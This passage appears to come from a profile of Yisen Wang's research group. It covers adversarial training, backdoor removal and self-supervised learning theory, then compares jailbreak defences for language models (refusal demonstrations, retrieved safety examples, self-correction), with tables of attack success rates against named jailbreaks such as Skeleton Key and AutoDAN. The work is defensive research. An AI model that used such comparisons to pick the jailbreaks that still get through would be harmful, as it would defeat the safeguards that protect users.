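min over w of [ max over v of ρ(w + v) ], with ‖v_l‖ ≤ γ‖w_l‖ in every layer l

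Here w stands for the weights, v for the change made to them, and ρ for the average loss on attacked images. Each training step on a batch of images has four parts:

1. Attack every image with ten steps of PGD.
2. Shift the weights in the direction that most increases the average loss on these attacked images. In the main tests γ was 0.005, so the shift in a layer was at most 0.5% of the size of that layer's weights.
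3. At the shifted position, compute the gradient that would reduce the loss.
4. Undo the shift, and apply that gradient to the original weights.

The limit is relative because the absolute size of weights means little. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output unchanged, but a fixed limit would affect the two versions differently. Shifting the weights once per batch was enough and added about 8% to training time.

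The effect on the gap follows from rewriting the quantity that training minimises:

ρ(w + v) = ρ(w) + [ρ(w + v) − ρ(w)]

The first term is the usual loss on attacked training images, and the bracket measures how steeply the loss rises nearby. Ordinary adversarial training reduces only the first term. This method reduces both, which moves training towards flatter regions of the loss landscape. In the experiments, larger values of γ gave flatter landscapes and smaller gaps between training and test robustness. The gap was smallest at γ = 0.02, but training robustness fell so far that test robustness fell too.

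Wu and colleagues also offered a theoretical justification based on a bound on the test error of a network with random noise in its weights. The sharpness term in that bound is an average over random shifts, while the method uses the worst shift. The worst case is at least as large as the average, so reducing it controls the bound. But the bound does not explain why the worst shift works better than random shifts, which barely improved robustness at any size. Random shifts flattened the landscape only when they were at least 60% of the size of the weights, and at that size the network could hardly learn.

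The table gives the percentage accuracy of large networks on CIFAR-10, first without and then with weight perturbation, at the most robust epoch. AutoAttack runs four different attacks, and an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. The results in the last row were obtained using extra unlabelled images.

| Training method | Unaltered images | PGD-20 | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
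|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 86.07 → 85.57 | 56.10 → 58.14 | 54.19 → 55.96 | 52.60 → 54.04 |
| TRADES | 84.65 → 85.36 | 56.33 → 59.27 | 54.20 → 57.07 | 53.08 → 56.17 |
| MART | 84.17 → 84.43 | 58.56 → 60.68 | 54.58 → 56.37 | 51.10 → 54.23 |
| TRADES loss with extra images | 89.69 → 88.25 | 62.60 → 63.73 | 60.47 → 61.62 | 59.53 → 60.05 |

The gains are modest, but without extra data they hold under the strongest attack, unlike the gains from Wang's 2019 schedule. The method also ranked first on the AutoAttack leaderboard at the time, both with and without extra data. For the smaller network, accuracy under attack at the final epoch rose from 44.44% to 54.73%, but most of that difference comes from preventing the late decline, which early stopping also does. At the best epoch, accuracy rose 2.6 points, from 52.79% to 55.39%. This was still a larger gain than those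 from the other remedies for overfitting in the comparison, none of which did better than early stopping.

Among the methods in the table that use no extra data, MART performs best against PGD-20 but worst under AutoAttack, 1.5 points behind standard adversarial training and 2 behind TRADES. It also comes last under an attack that needs no gradients, at 58.90%, compared with 61.10% for TRADES and 61.40% for standard adversarial training. Part of MART's apparent advantage in the earlier paper therefore came from attacks too weak to expose its flaws.

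Wu and colleagues warned against "overoptimism about AI safety". The method protects against the kind of attack used in training, which can change every pixel by only a limited amount, but an attacker outside the laboratory need not respect that limit.

Wu and Wang used a similar idea against backdoors in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021). A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a network during training, so that a small pattern in an image makes the network give the answer the attacker chose. Wu and Wang disturbed networks' neurons in the most damaging way and found that networks with backdoors failed much more easily than clean ones. They then removed the backdoor by removing the most sensitive neurons.

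Another 2021 project, *Unlearnable Examples*, adds small changes to personal photographs that lower the training loss, whereas adversarial training uses changes that raise it. A network trained on the altered photographs has almost no error left to correct, so it learns little that works on ordinary photographs. The project's code is pinned on Wang's GitHub profile.

### The 2021 seminar

On 16 June 2021 Wang organised and chaired an online evening session on robust machine learning for VALSE, a Chinese seminar series on vision and learning. Bo Li of the University of Illinois spoke about using human knowledge to make learning systems more robust. Huan Zhang of Carnegie Mellon University spoke about verification, which proves that no permitted change to an input can alter a network's answer. Because the proof also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, verification avoids the earlier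 problem with MART.

Li and Zhang then joined a panel with Cihang Xie of the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Xingxing Wei of Beihang University. One advertised question was whether adversarial training had hit a bottleneck, since robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still only about 60% and new papers were adding about 1%. This is consistent with the table above, where the best result under AutoAttack is 60.05%. Another was why adversarial training overfits so badly, the problem that weight perturbation had addressed the year before. Others were whether attacks on AI systems were a real threat in industry and whether existing network designs could ever be robust. The notice does not give Wang's own answers.

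The notice also lists Wang as an area chair for NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference, and an associate editor of the journal *Neurocomputing*. Area chairs oversee the reviewing of a group of papers and recommend which to accept. According to the notice, Wang's funding at the time included a grant from the National Natural Science Foundation of China and a subproject under the science and technology commission of China's Central Military Commission. The weight perturbation paper acknowledges support from the same foundation and from a fund run by the China Computer Federation and Baidu.

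### Self-supervised learning

Around this time, part of the group turned from defending networks to explaining how they learn without labels. Much of this work is about contrastive learning, in which a program makes two altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping it in different places. It then trains a network to produce similar features for copies of the same photograph and different features for copies of different photographs. These features work well for recognising classes, which is puzzling because the training doesn't use any information about which photographs show the same kind of animal.

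Yifei Wang, Zhang, Yisen Wang, Yang and Lin proposed an explanation in *Chaos Is a Ladder* (2022). If crops are tight enough, two from different cat photographs can look almost the same, for instance when both show only fur. Each crop is linked to the rest of its own photograph, so the similar crops indirectly link the two photographs. Chains of such overlaps can connect a whole class. Crops that are too mild don't form these chains, while crops that are too severe also link cats to dogs. The five used this reasoning to derive bounds on how well a simple classifier would perform with the learned features. Their argument requires overlaps to occur mostly within classes, which depends on the images and the cropping rather than the network.

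Zhang, Yifei Wang and Yisen Wang then studied masked autoencoders in *How Mask Matters* (2022). A masked autoencoder divides a photograph into small patches, hides most of them (often 75%), and trains a network to fill in the missing pixels from the visible ones. Unlike contrastive learning, it has no pairs of copies to bring together, so the two methods look quite different. Zhang describes the paper as a theoretical explanation that connects the two families of methods.

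The connection comes from patches that could complete more than one picture. For example, the same ear might fill the hidden patch in photographs of two different dogs. To reconstruct both well, the network must predict that ear from either set of visible patches. If each prediction is within 0.1 of the true patch, the two predictions are at most 0.2 apart. Good reconstruction therefore forces the network to treat the two dogs alike, just as a contrastive method would if given the photographs as a pair. Hiding more of the image creates more indirect pairs, which helps explain why such heavy masking works, but hiding too much also pairs images from different classes.

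The comparison also pointed to a weakness. A network that only brings features together can do so by making them all nearly the same. Contrastive methods prevent this by pushing unrelated images apart, and a masked autoencoder has no such push. It cannot give every image identical features, since it still has to reconstruct different patches, but its features may vary in only a few directions and waste the rest. Zhang and the two Wangs called their remedy U-MAE, for uniformity-enhanced masked autoencoder. It adds a penalty to the reconstruction loss:

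U-MAE loss = reconstruction loss + λ · average of (f(x) · f(x′))²

f(x) and f(x′) are the features of two unrelated images, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If both features have length 1, their squared product is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so the penalty spreads features over more directions. U-MAE improved the features on several standard image collections, which supports the diagnosis. The account of the indirect pairs is more idealised. Two real photographs almost never share an identical patch, so the argument depends on near matches having much the same effect as exact ones.

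NeurIPS 2022 selected the paper as a spotlight, which placed it in the top 5%, according to Yifei Wang. In 2023 the same three researchers extended the theory to models that learn from pictures paired with text.

### Awards

*Reparameterized Sampling for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) won the award for best machine learning paper at ECML-PKDD, a European conference. This was the main research prize of these years, and the paper was outside both lines of work. Yifei Wang puts the odds of winning at one in 685. He was first author, Yisen Wang was corresponding author, and Yang and Lin were the other two authors.

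A generative adversarial network has a generator, which turns a list of random numbers into an image, and a discriminator, which scores how real the image looks. The discriminator can also be used to filter out poor images. Earlier filters drew each candidate independently and then tested whether it should replace the current image. Most candidates were worse and were rejected, which wasted a lot of computation. The 2021 method instead creates each candidate by slightly changing the random numbers behind the current image, which has already passed the filter. This would normally distort the mix of images, because some are easier to reach than others, so the four researchers derived an exact formula for the acceptance probability that corrects the distortion. In their tests, the method needed fewer candidates and produced better images.

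Wang's university profile confirms the award and also lists a first prize in the science and engineering category at the 22nd Peking University Teaching Contest for Young Teachers. It does not give the year of the contest.

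## Language model safety and the present position (2023 to 2026)

In October 2023, part of Wang's group turned from image classifiers to language models, which write text by predicting what comes next. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer anyway. Jailbreaks work much like adversarial examples, but adversarial training, the group's main defence for images, is hard to apply to a model with billions of parameters. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) changed only the prompt, not the parameters, in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*. Zeming Wei was first author, followed by Yifei Wang, Ang Li, Yichuan Mo and Yisen Wang.

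### Refusals placed in the prompt

The defence uses in-context demonstrations, which are example questions and answers placed in the prompt to shift a model's behaviour. The developer gives a model one or two harmful requests without any jailbreak, saves its refusals, and puts these exchanges before every user's message. The examples need not be on the same subject as the message. Wei and colleagues also showed that harmful examples make a model less safe.

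They tested the defence on AdvBench, a collection of about 500 harmful requests. They used a search for refusal phrases and a second language model to check whether each attack had succeeded, and a person decided when the two disagreed. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks, first with no defence and then with two examples. The figures come from a revision of the paper that cites work from 2024.

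| Attack | Vicuna | Llama-2 | Qwen | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text optimised on other models | 60 → 4 | 21 → 0 | 35 → 21 | 1 → 0 |
| Prompts rewritten by another language model | 59 → 48 | 26 → 2 | 43 → 12 | 20 → 2 |
| Gradient search with the defence in place | 95 → 75 | 38 → 20 | 63 → 24 | – |
| Genetic search with the defence in place | 91 → 81 | 54 → 27 | 55 → 23 | – |

In their introduction, Wei and colleagues highlight the defence's result on Llama-2, where one example cut the attack success rate from 21% to 0%. That result comes from the weakest kind of attack in the table, where the attacker prepared the text on other models. When the attacker could search for a prompt that worked despite the examples, between 20% and 81% of attacks still succeeded. The defence gives only partial protection, though in every test it did at least as well as a written reminder to be safe.

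It also adds little running time, with two examples adding 2% for Vicuna and less than 1% for GPT-4. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, Vicuna's average score went from 70.3 to 69.8 and GPT-4's from 88.1 to 89.4. On MT-Bench, which scores open-ended answers out of ten, Vicuna went from 6.68 to 6.59 and GPT-4 from 8.89 to 9.24. Neither benchmark is designed to check whether the added examples make a model refuse harmless questions that merely sound dangerous.

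### How many examples are enough

Wei and colleagues also proposed a theory of why so few examples can work. They treat the model as a mixture of a harmful component and a safe one. A number k of safe examples is enough if

k ≥ (1/Δ)(ln 2 + ln 1/(1−λ) + ln 1/ε)

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the harmful component. Δ measures how easy the components are to tell apart. Each component's preferred answer must be more than e^Δ times as probable under that component as under the other. The harmfulness of an answer ranges from 0 to 1, and ε is how far the model's expected harmfulness may exceed that of the safe component alone.

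Each refusal in the prompt is evidence that the safe component is producing the answers. If Δ = 2, one refusal divides the odds of the harmful component by at least e², or about 7.4. With λ = ε = 0.05, the formula gives 1.87, so two examples are enough. No examples are actually needed in this case, because the harmful component starts with a weight of only 0.05, which already puts the model's expected harmfulness within 0.05 of the safe component's. Two examples would reduce that weight to about 0.001.

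The proof needs strong assumptions. Both components must give any request the same probability, whatever came before it, so the wording of a request cannot shift the balance between them. This assumption rules out one obvious way for a jailbreak to work. Each component must also answer a request the same way regardless of the earlier conversation, which real models do not do. The same Δ must hold for every harmful request.

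If all this held, the examples would reduce the odds of a harmful answer by the same factor whatever attack followed. The Vicuna results allow a rough check if the attack success rate is used as the weight of the harmful component. The success rate of the text optimised on other models fell from 60% to 12% with one example and 4% with two, which corresponds to a Δ of about 2.4 for the first example and 1.2 for the second. The success rate of the rewritten prompts fell from 59% to 51% and then 48%, which corresponds to a Δ of about 0.3 and then 0.1. At Δ = 0.1, the formula would require 38 examples in the case above instead of two. The theory correctly predicts that adding examples reduces harmful answers, but developers cannot use it to work out how many examples they need.

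### Later tests of prompt-based defences

Some of the same researchers later found that a fixed set of examples protects poorly against new jailbreaks. In *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested the 2023 defence against the Skeleton Key jailbreak on three small open models. The attack's average success rate fell only from 53.4% to about 41%, and on Qwen it rose from 42.9% to 48.0%.

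Their alternative chooses the examples separately for each message, from a database that starts with 50,000 plain harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. When someone discovers a new jailbreak, the developer applies it to a batch of harmful requests and adds the results, with refusals, to the database. A retrieval model turns each incoming message into a list of numbers, finds the stored requests with the most similar numbers, and places a few of them in the prompt with their refusals. The next table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the three models.

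| Attack | No defence | Fixed examples | Retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeleton Key (new) | 53.4 | 40.8 | 20.4 |
| ReNeLLM (new) | 58.3 | 20.3 | 9.7 |
| Translation (new) | 13.3 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Text optimised on other models | 34.9 | 9.9 | 2.5 |
| Prompts rewritten by another language model | 33.3 | 21.5 | 15.9 |

Before the test, Chen and colleagues added 100 examples of each of the three "new" attacks to the database. The results therefore show how well a developer can patch a jailbreak after finding it. The first users to encounter a new jailbreak would not have this protection. The retrieval prompt also includes an instruction to answer safely, which may account for part of the gain.

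Retrieval takes much more time and memory than using two fixed examples. In one benchmark run, it raised the total time from 48.9 to 81.4 seconds and memory use from 30.3 to 59.5 gigabytes, with the retrieval model accounting for nearly all the extra memory. Chen and colleagues consider these increases manageable. Some scores on ordinary tasks rose and others fell. On a programming test, Llama 3.1 dropped from 61.6 to 57.3, while Qwen rose from 67.1 to 78.7.

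Refusal examples can also interfere with other safety instructions. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, a different Peking University team (Yanshu Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined three refusal examples with two kinds of system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model). A role prompt describes the model as a safe assistant, and a task prompt gives it the task of answering safely. The table shows the percentage of safe responses to AdvBench requests under six jailbreaks.

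| Model | Role prompt | Role prompt and refusals | Task prompt | Task prompt and refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu 7B | 94.9 | 98.8 | 96.0 | 92.6 |
| Llama-2 7B | 95.5 | 97.7 | 92.7 | 92.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 94.6 | 99.1 | 96.5 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 98.8 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning mode | 90.8 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 61.5 |

Yanshu Wang's team concluded that refusals strengthen role prompts and weaken task prompts. The claim about task prompts is better supported. Their average gain of 2.2 points for role prompts excludes the reasoning mode, while their average loss of 8.7 points for task prompts includes it. When all five rows are averaged, refusals also lower safety under role prompts, by 0.9 points. The large losses in reasoning mode come from a single model.

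Much like Wei and colleagues, the team attributed the gains to evidence that pushes the model towards its safe behaviour, but one result fits this explanation badly. On Pangu, three harmless exchanges, including one about the capital of France, raised safety under the role prompt to 99.2%, slightly more than the refusals did. Under the 2023 theory, harmless exchanges should hardly help, because a safe component and a harmful one would be about equally likely to produce them.

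### Self-correction

A developer has to prepare refusals in advance, but a model that can evaluate its own answers could produce the feedback itself. In *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment*, Yifei Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied how a model could use such feedback without changing its parameters. Yisen Wang was the corresponding author. The prompt in their setting contains a question, several attempted answers and a score for each. The model is not given the correct answer and has to use the scores to produce a better answer than the earlier attempts.

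To make the problem tractable, they replaced language with numbers. The question is a vector x of length 1, the model's current prediction is Wx, and y₁ and y₂ are two earlier answers, of which y₁ has the higher score. A standard formula from preference learning, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that y₁ is the better answer:

P = exp(−|Wx − y₁|²) / [exp(−|Wx − y₁|²) + exp(−|Wx − y₂|²)]

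Training would adjust W to raise this probability. One such step, with step size η, moves the prediction by

2η(y₁ − β₁y₁ − β₂y₂)

where β₁ is P and β₂ is 1 − P. Suppose the better answer is 3, the worse one is 1 and the prediction is 2. The two answers are equally far from the prediction, so both β values are 0.5. With η = 0.1, the prediction moves by 0.2 × (3 − 2), to 2.2. If the critic had given the higher score to the wrong answer, it would have moved to 1.8.

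Yifei Wang and his co-authors proved that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can carry out this step while it reads the prompt. A transformer's attention forms weighted averages of the items in the prompt, and each layer can compute several at once in separate "heads". One head can pick out the answer with the highest score and another can form the average β₁y₁ + β₂y₂. To rank N answers, the construction needs N − 1 layers with three heads each.

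The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training finds them or that a language model corrects itself in this way. Experiments with small transformers trained on the numerical problem gave some indirect support. Networks with five layers did much worse than deeper ones, networks with a single attention head performed poorly, and using more than three heads brought no clear benefit. Random errors in the scores made the predictions worse, as the theory implies.

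The team then tried a simple version on real language models. The model answers, checks its answer, and uses the check to answer again. On Vicuna, this cut the success rate of a gradient-based jailbreak from 95% to 1%, and that of AutoDAN, which uses a genetic search, from 91% to 29%. Fixed refusal examples cut the success rates of the same two attacks to 4% and 86%.

The 4% is hard to compare with the 75% that Wei and colleagues measured for two refusals on the same model, also starting from 95%. The figures most likely differ because the attacker in the 2023 paper's test took the defence into account. Self-checking might also look weaker against an attacker who tried to fool the check. Self-checking is also slower, since the model has to write a check and a second answer.

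Self-correction also reduced social bias in most of the categories tested, and it helped more where the model's checks were more accurate. It depended on model size too, since a model with 1.8 billion parameters could not improve its answers even when the researchers supplied correct feedback.

ICML, a leading machine learning conference, held a workshop on in-context learning in Vienna on 27 July 2024. The workshop's programme lists a "Spotlight Awards Ceremony" followed by talks on three spotlight papers, beginning with the self-correction paper.

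### Reasoning length and vision

Yuyang Wu, joint first author of the self-correction paper, next led a study of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *When More is Less* that accuracy rises with the number of steps and then falls. Using more steps makes each one smaller and easier, but every extra step is another chance to make a mistake. If each step is right 99% of the time, a chain of ten steps is fully correct about 90% of the time, and a chain of fifty only about 61%.

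The best chains were longer for harder tasks and shorter for more capable models. During reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, the chains also became shorter as accuracy improved. Wu and colleagues reported practical gains from training on chains of suitable length and from filtering answers by length. They presented the work as a poster at a 2025 workshop on reasoning and planning at ICLR, another major conference. *When More Is Less* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later appeared in the main conference's proceedings.

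In 2026 the group also worked on models that answer questions about images. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied the reverse of an adversarial example, a change that should affect the model's answer but does not. They asked the same counting question about both pictures in each of 197 pairs, such as an ordinary ostrich and one edited to have three legs. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters answered correctly for 138 of the ordinary pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of the 138 pairs where it was right about the ordinary picture, it gave the same answer for the edited one.

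The model may have failed to detect the third leg, or detected it but not used it. To find out which, Zhou and colleagues trained a small network at each layer to read the count from the model's internal state. They found that the correct count was present in many of the failures. In 49.8% of the cases where the model gave the familiar wrong answer, the network at some intermediate layer assigned the correct count a probability above 50%. For a larger Qwen model, the figure was 62.5%.

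Zhou and colleagues next ran the model on the ordinary picture and replaced its internal state at one layer, at the last position of the prompt, with the state from the edited picture. Replacing the state at the start of layer 27 (of 36) moved the output towards the edited count by only 0.067 on the model's internal scale, while replacing it after that layer's attention step moved the output by 0.227. Replacing it at the last layer moved the output by 0.301, which is the whole difference between the two runs because no later layer remains to change it. About three quarters of the effect was therefore in place after layer 27's attention step. They did this experiment only on the smallest model, and the evidence from the other two is correlational.

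Zhou and colleagues also question what image benchmarks measure. They blurred the pictures in seven steps, until even outlines had disappeared, and counted the answers that never changed. On RePOPE, a test of whether an object is present, about half stayed the same, and more than 90% of these were correct. This does not show that the model ignored the original pictures, because a model that used the sharp picture properly and defaulted to "no" when the picture was too blurred would also keep all its "no" answers, most of them correct. The ostrich experiment is stronger evidence because the correct answer changes.

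Other recent work is less related to safety. Monet, a method that lets a model reason with internal visual representations as well as words, appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. Its first author, the doctoral student Qixun Wang, also lists in *Qixun Wang 王启迅* a 2025 paper with Yisen Wang on whether in-context learning works for tasks unlike those in training.

### Present post

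Yisen Wang is still an assistant professor. Peking University's *科研导师*, a list of research supervisors at the School of Intelligence Science and Technology, gives this rank and lists machine learning as Wang's field. According to the university's English profile, Wang has published more than 50 papers at leading venues. The main interests listed there, from self-supervised learning theory to graph learning, do not mention language models, although most of the papers above are about them. Wang's papers of 2024 and 2025 also list two other affiliations, the State Key Laboratory of General Artificial Intelligence and the university's Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

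The profile describes research and contains no statement by Wang on AI risk or on how governments should regulate AI. The papers on jailbreaks describe these attacks as a serious threat, but the papers are joint technical work and do not set out Wang's own views on policy.
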